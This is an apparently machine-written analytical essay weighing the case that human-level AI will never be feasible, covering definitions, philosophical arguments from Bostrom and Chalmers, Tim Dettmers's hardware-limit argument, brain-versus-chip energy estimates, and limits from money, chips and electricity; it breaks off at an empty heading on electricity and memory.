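# The case that the technology for human-level AI will never be reached

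## What it means to say that human-level AI will never be feasible

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially every task a human can do, at least as well. Most forecasts estimate when it will arrive. To say that it will never be feasible is to say that the computers, energy, data, ideas and functioning society it needs will never all exist at the same time. Someone can make this claim and still accept that the laws of nature allow a thinking machine. But the claim is stronger than saying that human-level AI will take a long time, and many of the arguments people offer for it support only that weaker claim.

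### What would have to be feasible

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do, and lists what this definition leaves open, chiefly cost. A system that did one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level in one sense, but no employer would want it. The project's surveys of researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The claim that the technology will never be reached is easier to defend under this stricter definition, because a sceptic could deny that anyone will ever reach HLMI while granting that a rich government might one day build a single, extremely expensive machine with human abilities.

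The term "human-level" also leaves open which human is meant. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that the term has no well-defined reference point. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes the average human as his standard. He also stipulates that intelligence is a matter of outward behaviour, which sets aside whether the machine is conscious. This vagueness is less of a problem for a claim of "never" than for a forecast of a particular year. Changing the standard from an average person to an expert might shift a forecast by a decade, but it makes no difference if technology stops well short of both.

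The technological base for human-level AI is the hardware, energy, data, methods and industrial capacity that it would require. It is convenient to speak of this base as having a single level, though different mixes of these ingredients might be enough. For example, one proposed path is to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that this project would need more neuroscience if the scan were coarser and the computer weaker. Anyone who argues for "never" has to show that technology will not reach any adequate mix, and a shortage of one ingredient may not be enough to show that.

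### Four routes to "never"

The opposing view is what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He reasons that general improvements in instruments and understanding make neglected work easier, until a capability that nobody prioritised takes only a tiny effort or someone stumbles on an indirect way to it. On this view, funders' choices affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

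Bostrom offers this as a conjecture. No finite period of failure could refute it, since success might still come later. It is useful here because it separates four ways in which human-level AI might never arrive.

**It is physically impossible.** The conjecture covers only what some possible technology can do, so it could be true even if human-level AI never arrives. The obvious difficulty for the claim of physical impossibility is the human brain. Chalmers argues that every organ appears to be a system of law-governed parts, and that if the brain is one too, a close enough emulation of it would behave as a person does. Some critics hold that thought depends on something no ordinary computer does. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, appeals to non-algorithmic quantum processes. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses those same processes. Human-level AI would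 be impossible only if the brain had some non-mechanical ingredient that affects behaviour and that nobody can copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for such an ingredient, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

**It is possible, but too hard however long people try.** According to Bostrom, if the work consists of many feasible steps, it will only take a long time, so the difficulty has to be one that can't be divided into such steps. His example is an enormously complex, error-intolerant system that nobody could build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. He thinks barriers of this sort are unlikely to block all the technologies that might transform the human condition. A sceptic about AI alone has less to show, but still has to rule out brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, the paths that Chalmers lists.

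Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a claim that falls between physical impossibility and hopeless difficulty. They call artificial general intelligence impossible, "not merely distant or difficult", yet they accept that the brain is physical and deny that the obstacle has anything to do with speed or hardware. Computers run algorithms that implement mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a human being in a natural and social environment. To simulate one brain from physics, an engineer would have to specify the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

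They argue that learning from data also fails because human behaviour is non-ergodic, meaning that the average along one history differs from the average across all possible histories. Past data may therefore be a poor guide to new cases. In an example they borrow from economics, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across players grows by 5% a round, but the typical player loses about 5%, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

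These premises don't seem to support the conclusion. People also learn from a finite past in a non-ergodic world, and human-level AI only has to match people, which is easier than modelling the world completely. Evolution also produced the brain without having a model of it. But Chalmers concedes in *The Singularity: A Reply* that intelligence may have evolved only by extraordinary luck, since any intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where it had evolved, however unlikely that was. He relies less on the evolutionary argument than on the one from emulation. Still, the claim that engineers will never repeat what evolution did is a claim about difficulty, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to defend it as one.

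**Human-level AI is attainable, but nobody ever develops it, although research continues.** If neglected technologies get easier to develop, something has to keep people everywhere from ever developing this one. The survey question about HLMI also includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". By that standard, HLMI is feasible in a society that has the whole technological base but declines to take the last step.

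**Research effectively ceases before human-level AI is reached.** In this case, the conjecture's "if" clause is not met. Extinction would end research permanently, and so would a collapse from which nobody recovers. A halt that ended after three hundred years would only delay the technology.

### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers allows for a halt in his premise that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". He uses "AI" to mean AI of at least human level and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He does not count everything that would keep AI from appearing as a defeater, because the prediction would then amount to "there will be AI unless there isn't". He divides defeaters into motivational ones, such as disinclination or active prevention, and situational ones, such as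 a disaster.

Chalmers's premise is that people can build human-level AI, or will be able to within centuries, and will do so if they want to and circumstances allow. The premise could therefore be true even if human-level AI never appears. Readers who cite Chalmers as predicting AI within centuries tend to omit his qualifier, "absent defeaters".

Chalmers remarks in a footnote that resource limitations could be classed either as unfavourable circumstances that keep people from using a capacity or as a sign that they never had it. In his later reply he lists them with the situational defeaters. If the Earth cannot supply the energy that human-level AI needs, his premise is true if the shortage counts as a defeater and false if it counts as a lack of capacity. Human-level AI fails to arrive in both cases, so for the question of whether it will ever be feasible, the shortage counts as a technological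 base that is not good enough.

### Slowing down is not enough

The required level is the level of technology that human-level AI needs, and the ceiling is the highest level that technology ever reaches or forever approaches. To say that human-level AI will never be feasible means that the required level is above the ceiling.

Evidence that progress is slowing does not establish that human-level AI will never be feasible. Suppose that technology gains one unit in the first century and less in each century after it. In one world the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In another, each gain is half the one before: 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Progress slows in both worlds, but only in the second does the total stay below a fixed limit, which is two units.

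| After century | Total if gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Total if gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 100 | 5.19 | just under 2 |

The total in the middle column eventually passes any level, because its terms can be grouped without end into sums greater than a half: 1/3 + 1/4, the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. A required level of 10 is reached only in the 12,367th century, which is very late but does not count as never. In the right-hand column, the amount left to gain halves each time, so the total approaches 2 but never passes it.

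A record of falling gains may fit both worlds, since they are identical for the first two centuries and close in the third. Even if there is a ceiling, the level required for human-level AI may be below it. With a ceiling of 2, technology reaches a required level of 1.9 in the fifth century, but never reaches a level of 2 or more. An argument from a slowdown therefore needs estimates of both the ceiling and the required level.

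The same arithmetic appears in the debate about what happens after human-level AI. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation of machines, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answers that his argument stipulates a minimum size for every step. This meets the formal objection, and the dispute becomes whether another step of that size is always possible. The same question applies to progress towards human-level AI.

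Forecasters who expect technology to reach a ceiling often try to locate it by fitting an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long dispute between Theodore Modis, who fits such curves to technological history, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects exponential growth. Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology levels off, but he expects a new one to take over each time. He maintains that he and Modis differ only over how long the levelling takes. Modis's record shows how hard it is to predict a ceiling from a rising curve. In 2005 he projected that internet use would stabilise at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still climbing. Internet use should be easier to project than technology as a whole, because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, while nobody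 knows the corresponding maximum for technology.

One technology can also have a lower ceiling than technology as a whole. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares pursuing human-level intelligence with current AI to trying to reach the Moon by aeroplane. A century of better aeroplanes will not get anyone there, and people will have to invent rockets. He adds that nobody yet knows how deep the gravity well is. On an Earth four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough. The required level of technology could then lie above the ceiling of what people can build, but Brooks does not claim that humanity is in that position. He concludes that human-level intelligence will stay out of reach for a long time of unknown length. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) separates the limitations language models have in principle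 from empirical ones. Even a proven limitation in principle would apply only to the kind of system it covers.

### "Never" and "not by 2100"

A forecaster might give a 55% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2100, a 30% chance that it arrives later and a 15% chance that it never does. Plotted against time, the probability that it has already arrived would reach 55% in 2100 and eventually level off at 85%, with the remaining 15% being the probability of "never". The probability of "not by 2100" would be 45%, but a reader given only that figure could not work out how much of it was for "never". Chalmers put his own credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, which leaves something under one-half for later arrival and "never" together, and he did not divide it between them.

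Bostrom asks doubters whether their scepticism is "really about ultimate feasibility or merely about timescales", and invites them to consider whether it holds over 50 years, then 200, then 10,000. He also discusses civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, and observes that if each cycle has some chance of being the last, the pattern ends with probability one unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough.

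The two series above show what "fast enough" means. Suppose human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first century. If the chance, given that it has not arrived yet, halves every century after that, the probability that it never arrives is about 81%. If the chance instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original 10%, the probability that it never arrives is zero, although there would still be a 59% chance that nobody had built it after ten thousand years. These figures assume that the required level is reachable. A forecaster who doubts that has to add the probability that it lies above the ceiling, and extra centuries do not change that part of the forecast.

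## Physical limits on computing hardware

An argument that human-level AI will never be reached must establish both a limit on the technology and what human-level AI would require. The most specific proposed limit concerns computer chips. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is best known for work that lets large AI models run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that digital computers are close to their physical limits and will stop well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a system that can do everything a human can, including physical work, so his AGI is close to human-level AI.

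### Dettmers's argument

The argument starts from the fact that a computer is a physical object. A chip has to bring together data stored in different places and then transform them. Smaller transistors make transforming data much more efficient but help far less with bringing them together, because the data still have to travel. The argument also relies on a general rule that each equal step of improvement takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, used to hide the rising demand for resources because they improved so fast that AI companies could take step after step without spending much more on each.

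Dettmers writes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once: arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, special circuits for multiplying matrices (Tensor Cores), faster memory, a unit for moving data, and then arithmetic with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He says better ways of linking chips within a rack or a data centre will run out in 2026 or 2027. He concludes that scaling has one or two more years left before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

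Suppose each step up in ability takes twice as much compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into a system. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, a company with a fixed budget can advance one step every two years. If chips stop improving, the tenth further step costs 1,024 times as much as today's systems, and the twentieth costs about a million times as much. Eventually nobody could afford the next step, so progress would stop rather than merely slow, provided that chips have stopped improving and nobody finds a way to get more ability from the same compute.

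Dettmers does address the second proviso, which is about how much a system learns from each calculation. He thinks the transformer, the design behind current language models, is close to physically optimal because it combines the simplest way of processing local information with the simplest way of pooling distant information. He offers no measurement to support this. His claim is also about how well the transformer suits the chip, and a system could suit the chip very well but still learn little from each calculation.

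He argues separately about robots that data from the physical world are too expensive to collect, specialised machines already run factories, and many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. His example of an unsolved problem with little money in it is stitching sleeves to a T-shirt. These are mostly reasons why nobody would pay for a general-purpose robot. They would keep human-level AI from appearing even if it were within reach, but they don't show that physical limits rule it out.

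### Why moving data costs so much

Chip designers have worried for decades about the energy needed to fetch data from memory. In 2014 the electrical engineer Mark Horowitz published figures that people in the field still use to explain the problem. On the chips he described, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one such number from memory outside the chip took about 650 or more. A chip that used each fetched number only once would spend over 99% of its energy on fetching. It would have to use each number about 160 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetching.

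Designers therefore keep data in caches, small stores of memory near the circuits that do the arithmetic. A processor has several, and Dettmers points out that the larger caches are slower than the smallest one, even though they use the same technology, because they are farther away. Memory now occupies almost all of a chip's area. He says a manufacturer could easily put ten exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second) of computing power on one chip, but the memory could never supply data fast enough to use it.

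In his slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), Stanford computer architect John Hennessy distinguishes latency, the wait for a piece of data to arrive, from bandwidth, the amount that can arrive each second. A chip can hide latency by doing other work while it waits, but parallel work cannot overcome a limit on bandwidth. Hennessy also notes that the time between chip generations is lengthening. He concludes that simply scaling up existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI, which is a milder claim than Dettmers's.

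### Whether chips stopped improving in 2018

Dettmers gives no data for the 2018 peak. A rough test is to compare the published specifications of two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the V100 of 2017 and the B200 of 2024. The V100 already had the first three features on his list, so their introduction can't explain any gain since.

| | V100 (2017) | B200 (2024) | Gain | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
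| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 125 | 2,250 | 18× | 5.4× |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 15.7 | about 75 | 4.8× | 1.4× |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 0.9 | 8 | 8.9× | 2.7× |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3× | |

NVIDIA doesn't publish list prices, but a B200 has sold for roughly three or four times as much as a V100, so performance per dollar has improved about as much as performance per watt. For the 16-bit arithmetic that AI training has mostly used, both have grown about fivefold in seven years, or about 27% a year. Dettmers's claim of a 2018 peak, as he states it, therefore looks false. It is much closer to true for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which has barely improved per watt. Memory bandwidth has grown half as fast as matrix arithmetic, as one would expect from his argument.

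Dettmers's argument about number formats is stronger. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, a paper by the chip manufacturer NVIDIA, reports that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers makes training 1.9 times as fast and triples peak throughput when a finished model is running, but lowers scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning by about one percentage point. Engineers have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, however, and only two more halvings would bring them to a single bit. Dettmers, who researches this question, thinks any further change will trade memory against speed without a net gain.

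According to Hennessy's slides, demand for AI compute grows fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs. Companies make up the difference by buying more chips, and how long they can continue depends on money and electricity.

### The deadline of 2020

Dettmers has made this argument for over ten years, in stronger terms each time. Dettmers (2015) compared the brain with artificial neural networks and concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. In 2020, in an online thread where AI researchers posted forecasts, Dettmers called AGI physically impossible with classical computers. He argued that structures can't be smaller than atoms, a surface can shed only a limited amount of heat, the speed of light is finite, and defects increase as manufacturers print smaller features. He wrote that computing hardware would reach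 all of these limits "within a couple of years".

He still thought a hundredfold gain in capability was realistic, with another factor of ten to a hundred from networks that use only part of themselves for each input. Quantum computers were his one exception. If their error correction scaled well enough, he thought they might overtake classical machines in 2035 and be enormously more powerful by 2037. If that failed, he expected AGI never to arrive.

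Compute that grows fourfold a year, as on Hennessy's slides, grows about a thousandfold in five years. That is still within the growth Dettmers allowed for, if one combines his two factors generously. His timing was wrong, though. NVIDIA released new GPU generations in 2022 and 2024, and in December 2025 he again wrote that the end was a year or two away. By then he had also moved the peak in performance per cost back to 2018, although in 2020 he had forecast that the limits were still ahead. Both accounts can be true only if all the gains since 2018 came from one-off features, and the 16-bit figures above are evidence against that. His latest deadline has not yet passed, although benchmark scores have continued to rise in 2026.

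When a predicted date passes and engineers haven't reached the physical limits, that is a reason to distrust anyone's ability to predict when they will. It doesn't refute the limits themselves, because the size of atoms still restricts how small components can be.

Dettmers's 2020 forecast of "never" depended at least as much on a standard of reliability as on the size of atoms. He required AGI to avoid the "silly" mistakes that a competent person wouldn't make. If a system only had to solve problems better than people on average and could still make stupid mistakes, he said, he would largely agree with a colleague on the same thread, who put most of his probability before 2100. The title of the later essay doesn't reflect this concession.

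### Comparing a chip with a brain

To know whether the ceiling on hardware is too low, one needs some idea of what human-level intelligence requires, and the usual place to look is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The comparison needs a lower bound too. The Landauer limit is the smallest amount of heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), it comes to:

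1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

AI researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, assumes that each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which makes the minimum energy about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. For current chips, the note uses a round figure of 10¹³ operations per joule, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which seems to be a peak value for low-precision arithmetic. On these figures, current chips use about three million times the minimum energy.

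Estimates of the brain's computation vary enormously. In a survey for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith found that most estimation methods gave between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ operations a second. The extreme was 10²¹, which Dettmers derived in 2015. Forethought's figure of 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime of learning works out at about 10¹⁵ a second over thirty years.

| Brain's operations per second | Joules per operation at 20 watts | Compared with a current chip | Power a current chip would need |
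|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (low) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | brain uses 200 times more | 0.1 watts |
| 10¹⁵ (middle) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | brain uses 5 times less | 100 watts |
| 10¹⁸ (high) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | brain uses 5,000 times less | 100 kilowatts |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | brain uses 5 million times less | 100 megawatts |

The table can't settle whether the brain is more efficient than a chip, because the answer changes between the first row and the second. But engineers can supply the power needed in every row. Even in the last row, matching one brain's arithmetic would take as much power as a large data centre uses, or five times as much if the chips reached only a fifth of their peak speed at full power. Using that much power to replace one office worker would be far too expensive to count as HLMI, but it would be physically possible.

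At the 10²¹ operations a second in the last row, the brain would use slightly less energy per operation than the Landauer minimum for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. So the brain can't be doing that much 8-bit arithmetic, and the figure must be the computation needed to imitate it digitally in one particular way. Dettmers multiplied 86 billion neurons by 200 time steps a second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, then by about 6,250 to account for branches of the neuron and recent time steps. This last factor assumes that every branch must interact separately with every synapse, although most synapses are on other branches, and that the simulation must go back over earlier moments instead of carrying forward a running total. Without it, the product is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, which is within the range Carlsmith found.

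If Dettmers is right about memory, the power a simulation needs depends on moving data as well as on arithmetic. A computer that stored one byte for each of those 860 trillion synapses and read every one 200 times a second would need to move about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ bytes a second. That is the memory bandwidth of some 21,500 B200 chips, which would draw about 21 megawatts. The arithmetic alone, at one operation per synapse, would take about 17 kilowatts, so the memory bottleneck raises the power needed more than a thousandfold. The hardware would still fit inside one data centre, and a program that skipped silent synapses would need less of it. This estimate leaves out the traffic between chips, which could be considerable.

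Learning takes more energy than running a trained system, but the amount is still small relative to the world's electricity supply. Thirty years at 10²¹ operations a second is about 10³⁰ operations, which current chips could perform at peak efficiency with about 28 terawatt-hours, roughly a thousandth of the electricity the world generates in a year.

All of this assumes that somebody has the right program. Nobody knows how to write down what the brain does, and without the right program, a machine with enough operations per second isn't intelligent. The comparison can only show that energy is not the obstacle.

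### How much room is left

A week after Dettmers published his essay, Dan Fu replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is a vice-president at Together AI, which sells AI computing and so has an interest in the answer. According to the summary of his case in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), the best training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and the figure is often below 10% when finished models answer requests. Existing models also lag behind advances in hardware, because companies trained them on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 latest-generation chips had yet to show their effect.

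The second point weakens Dettmers's case. He took Google's Gemini as a sign that progress might be levelling off, but a model released in late 2025 mostly reflects chips that its developer installed earlier, so it can't show what the newest chips will do.

The utilisation figure gives Fu's argument only limited support. Going from 20% to a perfect 100% is a fivefold gain that can happen only once, and with demand growing fourfold a year, it would cover about fourteen months. The circuits also sit idle partly because they are waiting for data, which is Dettmers's own complaint. Better software can reduce the waiting, but Fu would have to show by how much. Fu's reply does show that progress need not end within one or two years, but it leaves open whether it will end later.

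When Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, they agreed on a good deal. Fu said that AI agents could already help write the low-level code that runs on GPUs, which he considers one of the hardest tests. Dettmers said that people should use agents or be left behind. He values current AI, and disclosed that same month that a model had produced more than 95% of the wording of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. Much of their disagreement seems to be over what counts as AGI. Fu would accept a system that is generally useful, while Dettmers requires one that does everything.

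Forethought looks much further ahead and asks how far AI could go before it met physical limits, leaving aside money, regulation and diminishing returns. It uses an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that chips of the present kind could perform about 200 times more operations per joule. That is close to the hundredfold gain that Dettmers allowed in 2020, although he was talking about capability, not energy. The two sides disagree mainly about whether another kind of hardware can replace current chips.

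Forethought estimates that approaching the Landauer limit would give a total gain of about a factor of a million. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond that. Forethought adds a factor of 100,000 from building more chips and powering them with solar energy collected on Earth. These figures describe how much improvement physics allows, and nobody has shown that engineers could achieve it.

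The largest item is software, with a gain of about a trillion times, and it is also the least certain. Forethought projected that training a future model would take 10²⁹ operations, against 10²⁴ for a human lifetime, which suggests that software could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. It then multiplies this by between ten thousand and ten billion to account for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. The figure of 100,000 depends heavily on how many operations a second the brain is assumed to perform. If the brain performs 10¹⁸, a human lifetime comes to 10²⁷ and the gap shrinks to a factor of 100. With Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹, the projected model would already use fewer operations in training than a person does in a lifetime.

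### The brain as proof, and whether anyone could copy it

Whichever estimate is right, the human brain fits in a skull and runs on about 20 watts. If it is a physical system, as Chalmers's argument from emulation assumes, then no law about heat or the speed of light can rule out human-level intelligence on that much power.

Dettmers accepts this but denies that it helps. He argued in 2020 that the brain packs its computation far more densely than silicon ever will, and that a silicon structure of that density would overheat. Even with perfect cooling, nobody could manufacture it. Memory chips with a few extra layers already fail so often in production that they are barely worth making, and the manufacturing tools are close to their physical limits. Growing a brain biologically would require engineers to understand it protein by protein, and he thinks they never will, because their instruments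 are too large to reach all of its tiny, tightly packed parts. He grants that machines might surpass the brain by exploiting something it lacks, but they would be so unlike a human mind that he wouldn't call them AGI.

This answer overstates the importance of density, because the machine doesn't have to fit in a skull. A signal takes about five milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a computer could be the size of a city and still keep pace with the brain's signalling. Dettmers is right that large clusters waste effort on communication and that adding GPUs sometimes slows training, but this is because today's networks need to exchange data far more often during training than neurons do.

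The argument about instruments depends on the assumption that someone must measure a brain while it is intact. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's entire brain by cutting it into very thin slices and photographing each one. This is a long way from mapping a human brain, and wiring diagrams leave out most of the proteins, so doubt about a complete copy may well be justified for a very long time. As for manufacture, every human embryo builds a brain without outside tools. Engineers don't know how to direct that process towards a design of their own, but it shows that matter can be made to compute this densely and efficiently.

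He would also need to show that a machine must copy the brain's structure to match it. His belief that intelligence depends entirely on compute implies only that a machine with too little compute will fall short, and by most estimates of the brain's compute, enough is already available.

### What kind of limit this is

Dettmers's case is strongest for one kind of chip, the GPU. Ordinary arithmetic on GPUs has nearly stopped getting cheaper, memory lags behind, and using shorter numbers can bring little further gain. Companies that want more compute will increasingly have to build more data centers. If his rule about exponential resources also holds, transformers running on GPUs will eventually become too expensive to improve further.

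The essay does not show whether that level is below human-level AI, because it contains no estimate of what human-level AI requires. Dettmers's 2015 figure comes closest, and even that would require a data centre, not new physics. The argument also omits other hardware, as readers immediately pointed out. In a comment under the essay, Jeff Brower (2025) agreed with another reader that it ignores analogue devices such as memristors, which store a value as an electrical resistance and can calculate where the data already are. Their promised gains are unproven, but they are aimed at the memory bottleneck, and Dettmers himself made an exception in 2020 for a different kind of machine.

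Physical limits are more likely to make human-level AI too expensive than impossible. If the brain's computation is near the top of the published range and chips improve only another hundredfold or so, a machine with human abilities might always cost more to run than a person. Under the stricter definition, HLMI would never arrive. Expecting that outcome requires pessimism about the brain, chips and software all at once. Dettmers has argued for pessimism about all three, but his figure for the brain includes interactions that a simulation could probably skip, and his claim about the transformer doesn't settle how much a system could learn from each calculation.

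## Limits on money, electricity, chips and data

AI companies have improved their systems partly by using better chips, but also by buying far more of them. Their spending has grown much faster than the world economy, and at that rate it would eventually exceed the economy's entire output. The growth therefore has to slow at some point, and some forecasters expect it to slow around 2030. They conclude that human-level AI will either arrive by about then or take much longer.

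### A window that closes around 2030

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made this argument in 2025. He estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute, the product of the two, was growing about twelvefold a year. Todd uses "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks, which is less demanding than human-level AI because it excludes physical work.

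He expected a leading training run to cost about $10 billion by 2028, which Google or Microsoft could afford. Another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions, and the one after that would take trillions. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. AI chips would already use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use at least 40%. The number of researchers can't keep multiplying either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and a few more increases of that size would exhaust the supply of talented people.

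Todd expects these limits to start slowing progress between 2028 and 2032. AI could avoid the slowdown if it earned enough to pay for each new round of training, or if it took over enough of the research. He gives roughly even odds that transformative AI arrives by about 2030, though he says his estimate moves between 30% and 80% depending on the day. If it doesn't arrive by then, he expects the chance of its arrival in any one year to fall substantially, because both inputs will be growing more slowly. He estimates that with growth of only 50% a year, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5.

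Todd argues for "soon or much later" and says progress would slow gradually instead of halting. A sceptic who uses his argument to support "never" also has to explain why the slower progress would stop before reaching human-level AI.

### Compute grows faster than the supply of chips

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from Epoch AI's figure of roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

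For a while, the leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20%, and they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips.

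Training runs have also become longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run of more than about nine months is probably a mistake, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

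Construction takes longer as projects get bigger. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a company waits between planning a new AI model and releasing it:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
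| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay, so investors who want to see a return before they pay for the next increase must wait longer each time. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but these delays would push that to about 2035. Companies can beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI nevertheless expected a slowdown, though it thought companies could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by devoting more of their compute to training. Its *Trends in AI* now describes the growth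 in training compute and costs as apparently set to continue through 2030.

### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Microsoft recently cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity, the kind of delay Epoch AI described.

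Total company spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. At today's level of output, that spending could grow at most about a hundredfold, even if the world spent money on nothing else. Growing at 70% a year, it would reach that limit in about nine years.

The companies reached a financial limit much sooner. Epoch AI found from company filings that capital spending at five large firms was growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, three of the four largest spenders (Google, Meta and Amazon) spent more cash than they brought in, while Microsoft did not, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

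So far, the companies have responded by raising money from outside. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that five of them had raised $255 billion from investors by June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. This makes them more dependent on investors' confidence. In October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that it had burned through $9 billion in a quarter, and its market value fell by nearly $500 billion in a day. Yet its finance chief said spending would rise significantly in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year.

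Investors could stop the expansion long before the economy ran short of resources. But their decision would depend on what they expected AI to earn, and they could reverse it. A crash in AI shares might delay human-level AI by many years without putting it out of reach.

### Electricity, processors and memory

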